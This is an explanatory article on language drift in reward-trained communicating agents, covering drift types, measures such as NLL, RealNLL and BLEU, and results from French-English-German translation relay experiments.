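# Structural, semantic and pragmatic language drift, and the games that measure them

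## What language drift is and how it is measured

Language drift occurs when an agent's messages move away from the human language it first learned as it trains for a task reward. The agents are neural networks that exchange words to complete a task. For example, one agent may describe a picture so that another can pick it out of a set, or one may translate French into English and the other translate that English into German. Both start with passable English. After enough training, they usually perform the task better, but people often can no longer read their English, or can read it easily but misunderstand it.

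Language drift came up in work on dialogue systems. An agent that has only imitated human text tends to be fluent but not very useful. For example, *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) mentions agents that recommend generic locations to someone who wants to book a restaurant. Rewarding the agent for completing the task makes it more useful but also causes drift. Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used small recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, but *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports drift in large language models rewarded only for correct answers.

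### Imitation, then reward

Training usually has two stages. In the first, the agent imitates. It receives a human sentence together with whatever the sentence is about, and training adjusts its weights so that each next word becomes more probable given the words before it. For a picture $u$ with a human caption $c_1, \dots, c_T$, the quantity to make small is

$$L_{\text{imitation}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(c_t \mid c_{<t}, u),$$

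which is the form that Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, give for their captioning model. The human text need not concern the later task at all. In a follow-up paper, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, allow for a generic corpus, since its role is only to give the agent a reasonable starting point.

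In the second stage the agent works with a partner. The speaker produces the message and the listener acts on it (papers also call them sender and receiver, or instructor and executor). Ideally the listener would be a person, but training needs far more rounds than people can supply, and nobody can rerun a person to reproduce a result. So a second network plays the listener, and the two practise with each other, which is called self-play. A joint listener learns at the same time as the speaker, whereas a fixed listener is trained beforehand and then stays unchanged.

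Words are discrete choices, so the listener's error cannot pass straight back into the speaker's weights. Policy-gradient training gets round this by trial. The speaker samples a message, the listener acts, and the update makes the message's words more probable after a success and less probable after a failure. With REINFORCE, the standard version, the quantity to make small is

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\,r \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(m_t \mid m_{<t}, u),$$

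where $m$ is the message the speaker itself has just sampled and $r$ is the reward, +1 or −1 in the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues. Other experiments replace the discrete choice with a continuous approximation during training (the Gumbel-softmax estimator), so that the error can flow back after all. Lu and colleagues trained that way and saw drift too, so it can't be just a quirk of policy gradients.

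The two losses have the same form, but the first makes words that a person wrote more probable, while the second does this for the speaker's own words, weighted by whether the listener succeeded. No human-written words appear in the second loss. If a message that worked contains a wrong word, that word becomes more probable along with the rest, while a jointly trained listener learns to act on it.

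### Why reward leaves the language free

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) illustrates the point with a toy game. The speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". The listener then presses a red or a blue button. The pair earns a reward of 1 if the listener presses red for a triangle or blue for a square. The reward $R(o, a)$ depends on the observation $o$ and the action $a$, but not on the message $m$.

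Two codes therefore earn the maximum task score. In one, the speaker sends "push red" for the triangle and the listener presses red. In the other, the speaker sends "push blue" for the triangle and the listener presses red, while "push red" is sent for the square and the listener presses blue. Only the first code uses the words with their English meanings.

One might reply that agents with an English start have no reason to leave, since English is optimal too. The toy game lets one check this. Let $S$ be the probability that the speaker picks the message English would require, and $L$ the probability that the listener does what the message literally asks. The pair succeeds if both follow English or both reverse it, so with equally frequent shapes the expected reward is

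$$J = S\,L + (1-S)(1-L).$$

Training changes $S$ at a rate proportional to $L - \tfrac12$, and $L$ at a rate proportional to $S - \tfrac12$. Jacob and colleagues prove that if $S + L < 1$ at the start, the pair ends in the reversed code. For example, suppose the listener obeys "push red" 60 percent of the time and the speaker chooses the right English message 30 percent of the time. Training then moves the speaker toward English but moves the listener away from it twice as strongly, and the listener ends up never doing what the messages mean in English. If both had started above one half, they would have kept the English meanings.

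So drift is not inevitable, at least in this setting, because it occurs only when one agent starts out weak. The proof covers agents with a single adjustable number each, built so that different messages already tend to produce different actions, and Jacob and colleagues leave anything larger to future work. Still, a real vocabulary has thousands of words, many of them rare and badly learned in the first stage, and it would be surprising if none started out weak enough to drift.

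In larger tasks, English may not be among the best codes for a pair of networks. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020), a survey of agents that invent a code from nothing, discusses a game in which the listener must tell apart two photographs drawn from about 500 categories of object. The agents could use names for the categories, but two symbols might also be enough if the agents simply compare how bright the two images are in some patch. A replication suggests that they did something similar, since after training on photographs they could communicate about blobs of random noise nearly as well. These agents had never learned English, so the result is about invention rather than drift, but a pretrained pair has the same incentive in its second stage. The survey concludes that agents develop a code sufficient for the task, and that hoping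 for further good properties is "wishful thinking".

Human data narrows the range of languages an agent might learn, but does not determine which one it learns. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, treat a language as a mapping between observations and messages, constrained by both the human examples and the reward. Many mappings satisfy both constraints. They trained 50 agents from different random starting weights on a picture game with 10,000 human examples. The agents often made different predictions about the same picture, and they did slightly better with their own training partner than with agents they had not trained with.

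Preventing drift requires a constraint besides the task reward. Many experiments add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the speaker's word probabilities before and after reward training. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as one assigns low probability to words that are likely under the other.

### Three kinds of drift

Suppose the target picture shows a girl in a red coat feeding a duck by a pond. The listener has to choose between this picture and a second one, in which the same girl flies a kite by the same pond.

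Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. A speaker with structural drift might send "girl girl feed duck duck red". Each word keeps its English meaning, so a patient reader would probably still choose the right picture.

Semantic drift is a mismatch between a message's literal meaning and what it is about. For example, the message might be "A girl is feeding a kettle by the pond" when the picture shows a girl feeding ducks. The sentence is well formed, and the trained listener chooses correctly because "kettle" has come to stand for ducks during training.

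Now suppose the message is "A girl is standing by the pond". The sentence is fluent, but it is true of both pictures, so a person can only guess which one is meant. The trained listener picks the duck picture every time, because the speaker and listener have come to use that sentence for whichever picture is darker. This is pragmatic drift, a gap between how the trained listener interprets a message and how a person would.

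The three-way division comes from Lazaridou and colleagues. These kinds of drift can occur together, and they are harder to separate than the examples suggest. If an agent writes "kettle" to mean a duck, a person will misread it, so semantic drift normally causes misinterpretation too, as can badly broken grammar. Pragmatic drift can be identified separately only when people misread a message that is known to be fluent and true. An experiment's design can also rule out one kind of drift. In their larger experiment, a strategy game, Jacob and colleagues let the speaker choose only among the 500 instructions that human players had used most often. This speaker cannot lose its grammar, so any drift must be in how the speaker and listener use the instructions.

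The names for these types of drift vary between papers. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) refers to "syntactic" and "semantic" constraints on a message, where "syntactic" corresponds to structural. "Semantic drift" is also an older term in linguistics for ordinary historical change, such as a specific term becoming general or the name of a part coming to refer to the whole.

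The third kind, pragmatic drift, causes more confusion. Lu and colleagues list structural, semantic and "functional" drift. In their example of functional drift, an agent agrees on a deal and then carries out a different trade, so its action doesn't match its words. This is related to pragmatic drift, since in both cases a person who takes the words at face value will be wrong about what happens next. But a picture game in which the speaker takes no further action cannot show functional drift. Lazaridou and colleagues use "functional" differently, to describe learning from reward rather than from text.

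### How researchers measure it

The cheapest measure needs only a language model trained on human text and kept apart from the agents. It gives each word of a message a probability in light of the words before it, and the log-likelihood of the message is the sum of the logarithms:

$$\log p(m) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(m_t \mid m_1, \dots, m_{t-1}).$$

The NLL is the negative of this number, so a higher NLL means a less expected message. Nine words with a probability of one tenth each give an NLL of $9 \ln 10$, about 20.7. Since every word adds to the total, a long message scores worse than a short one of the same quality unless the total is divided by the length. The score also depends on the model's training data. Lee and colleagues, who take log-likelihood as a sign of "Englishness", plotted it using a model trained on Wikipedia text, although their agents were translating picture captions.

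Log-likelihood under a language model is meant to detect structural drift. The model's input doesn't include the picture, so the score can't show whether the sentence is true.

RealNLL, as the follow-up by Lu and colleagues calls it, reverses this measure by scoring how probable human-written sentences are under the drifting speaker. The two measures can disagree. A speaker that has come to produce only a few bland, correct sentences will get a good NLL, because each is likely under a language model, but a poor RealNLL, because the speaker gives little probability to most of what people write. RealNLL is also more closely related to KL divergence, because its average over human sentences equals the speaker's divergence from human usage plus a constant that depends only on the human text.

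Where a human reference text exists, one can count shared words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, does this for sequences of one to four words. Let $p_n$ be the share of the message's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, where a repeated sequence counts no more often than the reference contains it. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = \min\!\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\right),$$

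with $c$ the length of the message and $r$ that of the reference. The bracket is the geometric mean of the four precisions. $B$ is the brevity penalty, and without it a speaker could score well by sending only the two or three words it was sure of.

If the reference is "A girl is feeding a duck by the pond" and the message has "kettle" in place of "duck", eight of nine single words match, six of eight pairs, four of seven triples and two of six quadruples. The geometric mean of these precisions is about 0.60, and because the lengths are equal, the BLEU score is about 60. One wrong noun lowers the score by 40 points because every longer sequence containing it also fails to match. A correct paraphrase in different words could score even lower. In practice, researchers add up the counts over a whole test set before computing the precisions, so BLEU measures a speaker's output as a whole and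 is unreliable for a single sentence.

Long messages also lower BLEU, and reward training does little to keep a speaker's messages short. Lee and colleagues therefore cut off each English message at the length of its French source, so that a drop in BLEU would reflect a change in the language rather than message length.

BLEU detects drift in general. Lu and colleagues use it to measure the overall level of drift, reasoning that it picks up basic changes in both grammar and meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues count the overlap of single words and of three-word sequences separately, and treat both as stand-ins for semantic drift. This assumes that the human captions describe everything that is true of the picture. The researchers state this assumption, but a handful of captions can meet it only roughly.

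A grounding probe is a separately trained model that tests whether a message fits the image it should describe. Lu and colleagues give an image-ranking model the message and 20 images, the correct one and 19 distractors, and record how often the model ranks the correct image first. Guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time. Lazaridou and colleagues instead use a captioning model to compute $\log p(m \mid i)$, the log-likelihood of the message $m$ given the image $i$.

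Both designs are meant to catch semantic drift, so "kettle" should lower the score where "duck" would not. The captioning version also partly measures grammar, because a captioning model gives a garbled message a low probability whatever the picture shows. With either design, a probe's score is no longer independent evidence about a speaker that has been trained to raise it, as when Lee and colleagues made an image-ranking model part of the speaker's reward.

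None of these measures includes the second picture. "A girl is standing by the pond" passes the language model and the grounding probe alike, and it overlaps well with human captions. To find pragmatic drift somebody has to play the game. In a human listener test, a person receives the agent's message and the same candidate pictures that the trained listener would see, and chooses. Human success is the share of correct choices, and Lazaridou and colleagues take as their estimate of pragmatic drift

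$$\Delta = \text{success of the joint listener} - \text{human success}.$$

They collected 400 human judgments for each speaker. They also mixed the messages of similar speakers within a session so that the judges could not adapt to one model's habits. A person who plays long enough with one speaker can learn its private code, just as the joint listener did, and the gap would then close even though the language was as strange as before.

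$\Delta$ is a rough measure. Careless judges increase it, and it can be negative because people may be better at interpreting pictures than a small network is. Lost grammar and changed word meanings also lower human success, so a large $\Delta$ indicates pragmatic drift in particular only if the other measures have remained good.

### What a testbed needs

An experiment on language drift needs a task score to distinguish drift from general decay. If the English gets worse and the task score also falls, training most likely went wrong. A task score that rises while the language scores fall indicates drift, because the listener is evidently using information from messages that are no longer English.

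A game that measures drift also needs a record of what each message was supposed to mean. This is the target picture in a picture game, the source sentence in translation, and a table with one correct word for every property in the simplest artificial games. Open-ended conversation has no such record, so if a negotiating agent writes something odd, an observer may be unable to tell whether a word has a new meaning or the agent is making a mistake or bluffing.

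Measuring drift also requires a human standard, either sentences that people wrote for the same content or people who will act on the messages. People also fail at hard pictures, so the standard needs a ceiling that shows how well humans do. Lazaridou and colleagues ran their game with humans on both sides before they used it to judge any network. The comparison should also include the speaker's scores from just before reward training, to separate drift from errors in English that were already there after the imitation stage.

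Many tasks that seem natural choices do not meet these requirements. Lee and colleagues argue that navigation, game-playing and dialogue lack either clearly defined metrics or readily available human language, so they chose translation through a middle language. Their picture captions exist in French, English and German, which provides a human sentence at every step in the translation. The reward training does not need the English captions, so they can be kept for evaluation.

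## The French–English–German translation relay

Lee and colleagues built their relay from two small translation networks. The speaker takes a French picture caption and writes an English sentence. The listener receives only that sentence and translates it into German. In the basic version, only the German is scored, so the English can become anything the listener can use.

### The reward

Let $f$ be the French caption, $m$ the English message that the speaker samples, and $d$ the human German caption. The speaker's reward is

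$$R = \log p_{\text{listener}}(d \mid m),$$

the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the human German sentence after reading the message. This reward comes in degrees. If the listener gives each word of an eleven-word German caption a probability of 0.5, the reward is $11 \ln 0.5$, or about −7.6. A clearer message that raised each probability to 0.8 would earn about −2.5.

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so using $R$ directly would make every sampled message less probable, including the good ones. The speaker's objective therefore subtracts $b_t$, a prediction of the reward from a separate small network, and training tries to make this sum large:

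$$\sum_{t} (R - b_t)\, \log p(m_t \mid m_{<t}, f).$$

Training makes the speaker more likely to repeat a message when the listener does better with it than predicted. An added entropy term encourages the speaker to keep trying words to which it assigns low probability. The listener has the human German caption to copy, so it learns by ordinary imitation. It is a joint listener, meaning that it learns from whatever English the speaker sends.

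In other runs the researchers added one or both of two further terms:

$$R = \log p_{\text{listener}}(d \mid m) + \beta_{\text{LM}} \log p_{\text{LM}}(m) + \beta_{\text{G}} \log p_{\text{G}}(i \mid m).$$

The middle term is the log-likelihood of the message under a language model. The last term comes from a model that matches captions with images, and is high when the message picks out its own picture $i$. The weights $\beta$ set how much each term counts. Lee and colleagues also tried giving the language-model reward after every word instead of once per sentence, but this made the results worse. They suspect that the speaker optimized mainly for this frequent reward and too little for the German translation.

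### Two kinds of text

Both agents first learned from IWSLT, a collection of translated TED talks. The speaker learned French to English and reached 34.05 BLEU on held-out talks, and the listener learned English to German and reached 21.94. For the game they switched to Multi30k, a set of about 30,000 pictures with a caption in each language. The two datasets don't overlap, so agents trained on talks now had to translate picture captions.

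When the researchers connected the two agents without further training, the German translations scored only 16.30, which they attributed to the change of subject. Translating through a middle language also lowers quality, because the speaker's mistakes carry over to the listener. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports a similar loss when large language models pass a text along a chain of translations, with more distortion in longer chains.

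The captions were first written in English, which matters for the relay. Elliott, Frank and colleagues (2016), in *Multi30K*, took English captions averaging 11.9 words from an older collection, Flickr30k, and paid professional translators to translate one per picture into German without seeing the pictures. One translator, given a caption about a girl "gliding" down the street, chose a German verb that means floating, although she was on skates. The French translations came a year later. *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation* (Elliott, Barrault and colleagues, 2017) describes how twelve crowd workers translated the English captions with the picture and a machine translation in front of them.

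The translator who wrote each German caption had seen only one English sentence. If the speaker recovered that sentence, the listener would have everything the human translator had. This makes English about as good a middle language as the game could have, and it rules out the explanation that drift occurs because English lacks something the German requires.

The agents never train on the English captions. If the speaker could imitate them during the game, it would be impossible to isolate the effect of the German reward. However, the image-matching model and two of the four language models trained on Flickr30k, the source of the English references. Runs that used these models for extra rewards probably passed some knowledge of the reference captions to the speaker.

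The researchers also had to cap each message at the length of its French source, because the game doesn't penalize extra words and repetition may even help the listener. Without the cap, the speaker's messages became excessively long and repeated the same token. The listener needed no cap because it learned where to stop from the human-written German.

The limit makes BLEU easier to interpret, but it also hides some of the drift, because endless repetition is a departure from English. Lu and colleagues reran the relay and found that the limit only slowed the drift.

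### What happened to the scores

The table gives the results on the captions. Where a standard deviation stands in brackets, the score is an average over three runs.

| What was trained, and on which reward | Text behind the language model | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | none | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener only, speaker frozen | none | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, German reward only | none | 12.38 (0.67) | 24.51 (1.48) |
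| Both, with image reward | none | 14.20 (1.58) | 26.23 (1.08) |
| Both, with language-model reward | Wikipedia | 21.63 (1.25) | 26.88 (0.12) |
| | MS COCO captions | 25.05 (1.40) | 27.66 (0.34) |
| | Flickr30k captions | 24.85 (1.14) | 27.60 (0.27) |
| | all three | 23.60 (1.05) | 27.67 (0.39) |
| Both, with both extra rewards | Wikipedia | 23.65 (1.91) | 27.87 (0.15) |
| | MS COCO captions | 26.24 (0.28) | 27.86 (0.24) |
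| | Flickr30k captions | 25.99 (1.62) | 27.82 (0.41) |
| | all three | 24.75 (0.40) | 28.08 (0.73) |
| One network, French straight to German | none | no English | 30.73 |

With only the German reward, the German score rose by about 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. This is a clear case of drift, since the listener's German translations improved even though the English it was translating from got worse.

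Drift contributed little to the improvement in German. When the speaker was frozen, its English could not change, yet the German score still rose from 16.30 to 22.37 because the listener adapted to captions and to that speaker's mistakes. Letting the speaker change as well raised the German score by only another 2.14 points and lowered the English score by 14.80. Even that 2.14-point gain is uncertain, because the German score of the drifting pairs had a standard deviation of 1.48.

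The rest of the table is evidence that drift did not help the agents do the task better. Every pair with a language-model reward kept much more of its English than the unconstrained pair and also produced better German, with scores between 26.88 and 28.08. If the unconstrained speaker had found a private code that worked better than English, keeping the speaker close to English should have made the German worse.

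Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards help by narrowing the search. The vocabulary has roughly 20,000 tokens, so a message of twelve tokens can take about $4 \times 10^{51}$ forms, and the speaker gets a single number back for each one it tries. An unconstrained speaker apparently ends up with a mediocre code, while a language model keeps it near sentences that the listener can already translate. A larger network with far more training might still find a non-English code that beats 28 points, though these networks didn't.

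### What the drifted English looked like

One French caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The unconstrained speaker sent "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by five more copies of "table". The message contains neither "man" nor "jacket", but the listener still wrote a fluent German sentence about an older man looking at the table, with a black shirt in place of the jacket.

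Across the unconstrained speaker's messages, about 35 percent of tokens repeated one from earlier in the same message, compared with about 9 percent in human captions. Its messages averaged 9.2 different tokens, compared with 11.9 in human captions, even though its vocabulary over the whole set was slightly larger (3,197 different tokens compared with 3,046).

These figures fit what Lee and colleagues describe as a flatter distribution of word frequencies. In ordinary English, a few words such as "the" and "of" make up a large part of any text. The unconstrained speaker used its most frequent words much less than people do and used rarer words more. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because frequent words do little to distinguish one caption from another. That seems right for this task, since a listener that has learned German can supply its own articles, and the speaker gains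 almost nothing by including "the".

Besides this structural drift, the relay changed the meaning of at least one word. In one trained model, the speaker used "punk" to mean a child, writing it in 15 of the 35 development-set examples whose English reference contains "child". For a child sitting on a rock, it sent "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener's German matched the human caption word for word.

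According to Lee and colleagues, nothing in the training data connects "punk" with children, so the agents must have made the connection during the game. They probably did so by accident. If the speaker once tried "punk" in a message that was otherwise clear enough for the listener to guess "Kind", the German for "child", the reward would have strengthened the wrong word along with the right ones.

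Fifteen out of 35 is too many for a slip, but well short of a complete exchange of one word for the other. The researchers found this change by reading the messages, and nobody checked every word for a new meaning, so we don't know how common such changes were across the vocabulary. They saw fewer similar cases in speakers with a language-model reward, and none in speakers with both extra rewards.

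### More probable English, less faithful English

The most useful result comes from comparing speakers that had only the language-model reward with speakers that also had the image reward. During training, the researchers tracked the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the messages under a language model trained on Wikipedia text. The unconstrained speaker's NLL rose quickly, as expected from messages like "table table table". The speaker with only the language-model reward reached a slightly lower NLL than the speaker with both rewards, so its English was better by this measure. Yet its English BLEU was lower. With the Wikipedia language model, it finished at 21.63, while the speaker with both rewards finished at 23.65.

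This can happen because the reward term $\log p_{\text{LM}}(m)$ depends only on the message, so a sentence gets the same score whether or not it translates the source. In an invented example from Lee and colleagues, the intended message is "2 elephants and 1 lion", but "Democracy is a political system" would also score well under the language model.

The German reward stops the speaker from going that far but still allows smaller losses. For the old man in the black jacket, the speaker with the language-model reward wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", plus some stray quotation marks. It left out the colour. Each extra word multiplies the sentence's probability by a number below one, so leaving out an adjective usually makes the sentence more probable. The colour was missing from the German as well, so the German reward was evidently not enough to prevent the omission. With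 the image reward added, the speaker wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table". Including "black" makes the sentence less probable but helps to identify the picture.

Lee and colleagues also calculated the percentage of English reference words in each class that the speaker used.

| Reward | "to" | Full stop | Determiners | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
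| German only | 22 | 36 | 57 | 38 | 17 | 32 | 26 |
| With language model | 55 | 84 | 72 | 39 | 18 | 21 | 25 |
| With language model and image | 62 | 88 | 74 | 43 | 26 | 33 | 29 |

The language-model reward restored much of the grammar. Recall of "to" and of full stops more than doubled. Recall of nouns and verbs rose by one point each, while recall of adjectives fell from 32 to 21. The image reward restored recall of adjectives and raised recall of verbs from 18 to 26. NLL and BLEU show the same split, but the recall figures also show which words are responsible.

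The researchers take the top row to show that the unconstrained speaker gave up function words and did relatively better with content words. That holds for "to" and for full stops. But the speaker still got 57 percent of the determiners, a higher share than for any class of content word, and it did worst on verbs, at 17 percent. The function words stand out mainly because a language model repairs them easily.

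These percentages need some caution. They come from the TED talks, not from the captions the agents had just been training on, and they count a correct synonym as a miss. The table also has no row for the speaker before the game, so it shows how the rewards compare but not how much the percentage for each class of word fell.

The language-model reward also caused some structural drift. Quotation marks, which are common in the text that language models learn from but rare in picture captions, became the speaker's second most frequent token, after "the". The speaker also used a smaller vocabulary, with 2,438 different tokens on the captions, and overused the most frequent ones. Its word frequencies therefore departed from normal English in the opposite direction from those of the unconstrained speaker. With both rewards, the frequencies stayed closest to those from before the game.

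Adding only the image reward raised English BLEU slightly, from 12.38 to 14.20. Lee and colleagues find this unsurprising, since BLEU mostly measures surface form. The image-matching model is also poor at detecting bad grammar. It was trained to distinguish a picture's caption from the captions of other pictures, all written by people, so it never had to reject text that contained the right nouns in a jumbled order.

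### How far the results can be trusted

This experiment records drift more exactly than most because it has a human sentence for comparison at every step. Freezing the speaker separates the listener's learning from the speaker's drift. The drop from 27.18 to 12.38 is far too large to be chance variation across three runs.

The benefit of adding the image reward to the language model is less certain. It raises the English score by 2.02 points with the Wikipedia model and by between 1.1 and 1.2 points with the others, while the standard deviations between runs go up to 1.91. Lee and colleagues report a significance test with $p < 0.02$ for every language model. But the test compares sentences from the median run of each kind, so it shows that those two speakers differ and is much weaker evidence that the difference would hold across new training runs. Still, the image reward raised the English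 score in all five comparisons, including the one without a language model, so the direction of the effect is credible.

The language model's training text made at least as much difference as the pictures. A speaker whose language model had learned from MS COCO captions scored 25.05 in English without any image reward, while one with the Wikipedia model scored 23.65 with the reward. The researchers point out that the image reward still helped when the language model was trained on all three collections, raising the score from 23.60 to 24.75. But the MS COCO model without the image reward beat both of those scores with less text.

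This makes the English scores harder to interpret. The speaker was first trained on lectures, and a language model trained on captions can teach it stock caption phrases, such as "a man in a", that raise BLEU. A higher English score in these runs may therefore partly reflect better caption style instead of less drift. The Wikipedia runs avoid this problem only when the image reward is off, because the image-matching model also introduces caption language.

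Captions are also easy for an image reward because they are short and nearly everything they describe is visible. A picture can show that a jacket is black, but it's hard to see how one could show a promise or a condition. The small gains on the TED talks suggest that some of the benefit carries over to other text, though the researchers tested relays only on captions.

The networks were tiny by later standards, with a single recurrent layer of 256 units in each agent. The speaker's English was imperfect before the game began, so some of the errors in the examples, such as "a old man", may be left over from that stage. Small size is probably not the only cause of the drift, because Sullivan and Koller also find drift in much larger networks that learn new reasoning tasks from rewards for the final answer.

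Lee and colleagues call the drifted language "not fully interpretable to humans", based on their own reading of the examples. They did not ask anyone to translate the English messages or choose a picture from them, so the relay cannot detect pragmatic drift or show how much structural and semantic drift would matter to a human reader.

BLEU is a poor substitute for such a test. Suppose the reference is "a child sitting on a rock". Anyone would understand "a child sitting sitting on on a rock", but it scores 0 as a single sentence because no four words in a row match the reference. "A punk sitting on a rock" scores about 54, even though it would lead the reader to look for the wrong person.

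## Later relay experiments that score grammar and meaning separately

English BLEU can fall because a speaker has lost its grammar or because it has changed what its words mean. To separate the two, Lu and colleagues reran the French–English–German relay with three scores for the English. BLEU measured overall drift, NLL under a language model trained on picture captions measured structure, and image retrieval (picking the right picture out of 20) measured meaning.

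Lu and colleagues used networks and data close to those of Lee and colleagues, but replaced policy gradient with the Gumbel-softmax estimator. This let them backpropagate the listener's translation error directly to every word choice, instead of scoring each message with a single number.

The table gives averages over five runs, taken where the German score was highest. Supervised self-play adds imitation of the original TED-talk translations to every training step, weighted by $\alpha$.

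| What was trained | German BLEU | English BLEU | NLL | Right picture ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Listener only, speaker frozen | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Both, unconstrained | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Both, message length capped | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| Supervised self-play, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
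| Supervised self-play, $\alpha = 1$ | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, $\alpha = 5$ | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

### Unconstrained and capped training

Lu and colleagues write that unconstrained training raised German BLEU by 11.32 points and lowered English BLEU by 10.2 points, but their table shows an English drop of 14.9 points. They don't explain the difference. The two English figures may come from different times in training.

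All three English scores worsened. The NLL values are presumably averages per token, since 2.49 would be far too low for a whole caption. If so, the language model assigned a typical token a probability of about 1 in 12 before training and about 1 in 200 afterwards. The image ranker's success rate fell to 9.7 percent, compared with 5 percent for random guessing.

Capping the messages at the length of the French source reduced the drop in the English score to 6.0 points. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the score fell by nearly 15 points under the same cap. The amount of drift therefore seems to depend heavily on the training method, although the two starting speakers also differed somewhat.

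The capped run is also the clearest case of grammar degrading much more than meaning. Its NLL was almost as bad as without the cap, but the image ranker still succeeded 18.9 percent of the time, only three points less than before training. The messages were very improbable English, but they kept most of the content that identified the picture. Without the cap, messages often ended in a string of full stops or word fragments, which may account for much of the larger drop in the retrieval score.

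Some word choices improved during unconstrained training. In the published samples, the speaker at first wrote "brown soil" for a brown floor and described black uniforms where the reference has blue ones. After the training it wrote "brown floor" and "blue uniforms", though with rows of full stops at the end. The German captions contain these details, so the task can teach a speaker trained on lectures the right words for pictures while its grammar deteriorates. A retrieval score averages these corrections with any new errors the speaker makes.

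Letting the speaker change raised German BLEU by about five points over freezing it, a larger gain than in the original relay. That gain still did not require drift, because supervised self-play with $\alpha = 1$ and seeded iterated learning both reached slightly higher German scores without losing English BLEU.

### More probable sentences that fit the picture no better

In seeded iterated learning, a copy of the speaker trains with the listener for a few thousand steps and then translates a set of captions. The original speaker learns to imitate those translations for a few hundred steps, and the next round starts from this updated speaker.

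With this method, NLL improved by 11 percent according to the text (nearly 14 percent according to the table), while image retrieval stayed flat. The speaker's sentences became more typical of English but no more informative about the picture. Lee and colleagues had seen a similar result when they rewarded a speaker for probable English, but this method used no language model in training.

The improvement seems to come from the imitation step. Lu and colleagues measured NLL before and after each imitation step, and in most rounds the imitating speaker had a lower NLL than the copy it learned from. A few hundred training steps are apparently enough for the speaker to learn the regular patterns in the copy's English but not all of its oddities. Adapting to the new subject may also have helped, because the speaker had started on lectures and the language model had learned from captions.

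The speaker still wrote some nonsense despite a low average NLL. It described a man cooking burgers on a black grill as "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue". In another sample it wrote that a woman was playing "on his violin", although before the game it had correctly written "her". The sentence with "his" is grammatical and fits the picture apart from that pronoun, so neither NLL nor image retrieval is likely to detect the error.

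The retrieval score is also a coarse measure. The ranker failed on 78 percent of messages before any reward training, so further damage to those messages could hardly lower the score. The results table has no row for human captions, so it is impossible to tell how much of this failure was due to the ranker.

Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose the better of two English sentences, sometimes showing them the French source. Without the source, people had to judge mainly by grammar, but seeing it let them judge meaning too. The unconstrained speaker lost to every alternative in both tasks.

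People preferred seeded iterated learning to the speaker before the game 60 percent of the time when they could see the French, but only 41 percent of the time when they couldn't. The automatic scores showed the opposite pattern, since NLL had improved and image retrieval had not. But there were only 315 comparisons with the French and 638 without it, spread over ten pairings, and the researchers say the differences among the better methods are inconclusive. The human test confirms the severe drift but doesn't show which of the better speakers had the better grammar or meaning.

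### Two likelihoods that disagree

In their follow-up paper, Lu and colleagues added RealNLL, the speaker's negative log-likelihood on human sentences. In the relay, it is the average of $-\log p_{\text{speaker}}(h \mid f)$ over French captions $f$ and their human English translations $h$.

Suppose people call a certain object a "grill" 60 percent of the time and a "barbecue" 40 percent of the time, and the language model has learned these proportions. A speaker that matches them scores about 0.67 on both NLL and RealNLL. If the speaker instead says "grill" 99 percent of the time, its NLL improves to 0.51 because it nearly always uses the more common word. Its RealNLL worsens to 1.85 because it gives a probability of 0.01 to a word that people use 40 percent of the time.

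Seeded iterated learning produced this kind of disagreement. It had a better NLL than supervised self-play in the first paper, but a much higher RealNLL in the follow-up. Lu and colleagues attribute the high RealNLL to the speaker never training on human text again after its first stage. The imitation method probably adds to the problem, because the copy outputs only its most probable word at each step, so the original speaker never trains on alternatives to which the copy gave nearly the same probability.

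The mathematics shows why NLL can't distinguish a more natural speaker from a narrower one. If $P$ is the speaker's distribution over messages and $Q$ the language model's, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim P}[-\log Q(m)] = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q),$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy, a measure of how varied the speaker's output is. The left side is the average NLL. It falls if the speaker moves closer to the language model, but it can also fall if the speaker simply becomes less varied.

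The follow-up also tested a supervised variant of seeded iterated learning, in which the practising copy imitates the TED-talk translations while it trains on the task. This variant finished with the highest English BLEU and a better NLL than either seeded iterated learning or supervised self-play, the two methods it combines. Its RealNLL was better than the former's but worse than the latter's, so which speaker drifted least depends on whether drift is measured by NLL or RealNLL. A narrow range may not matter much for a speaker that must produce one acceptable sentence, but it would not have shown up in BLEU and NLL alone.

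### A collapse late in training

Supervised self-play looked stable in the first paper, but when Lu and colleagues trained it for longer in the follow-up, its English BLEU collapsed suddenly and reproducibly after about 150,000 steps. A larger $\alpha$ could delay the collapse but lowered the German score.

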